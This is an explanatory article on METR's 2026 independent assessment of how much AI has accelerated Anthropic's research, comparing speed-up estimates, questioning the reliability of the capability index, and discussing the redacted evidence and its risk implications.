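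Unreleased models make it harder to defend. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Three models that Anthropic trained between the summer and October helped raise the estimated speed-up. The next table gives the successive estimates.

| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
|---|---|
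| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 |

The estimate of 1.9 compares a rise of about 15 points a year before October 2025 with about 29 points a year since, according to Globaia. The Mythos Preview jump is less than half of the extra 14 points a year, so it can't account for the whole increase.

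METR gives two possible reasons why the ratio drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025 and partly catching up since, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these tests, which would make the old pace look too fast and 1.4 too low. The second possibility is a version of the problem Lewis describes, because the ratio depends on how the tests and the models shaped each other.

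His objection to such scales is fairly strong for Anthropic's index, because the company's staff write most of its tests, presumably to tell their own latest models apart. If those tests overstated recent gains by a third, as in the earlier example, the speed-up would be about 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 probably measures only the scatter of scores around the two lines, so it doesn't account for errors in the scale itself. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. METR adds that the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

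The set of tests has already changed once. Anthropic estimated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 tests, down from 25 for earlier releases. All the plotted values moved, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, but only slightly, which is mildly reassuring.

Anthropic is also better placed than Epoch AI to answer the objection, because it can still run its own old models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data even included an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic could run every Claude model on one fixed set of tests and publish the slopes before and after October 2025, fitted with several curve shapes, without revealing how it trains its models.

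Outsiders can't do this themselves, and they can't see most of METR's other evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Besides using the index, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and interviewed about 15 staff. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said they worked up to 12 times as fast, and concluded that the true speed-up could be anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3.

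The exact number matters for assessing risk. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version stated this less confidently, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

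According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's doubling into its model on 10 November, and all six authors now expect an AI researcher better than any human to appear during 2027. The model gives about two years' worth of progress in 2027 if the speed-up was a single jump to a higher but steady pace, and four or five if each gain speeds up the next. Index scores from a single year aren't yet enough to tell which is right.
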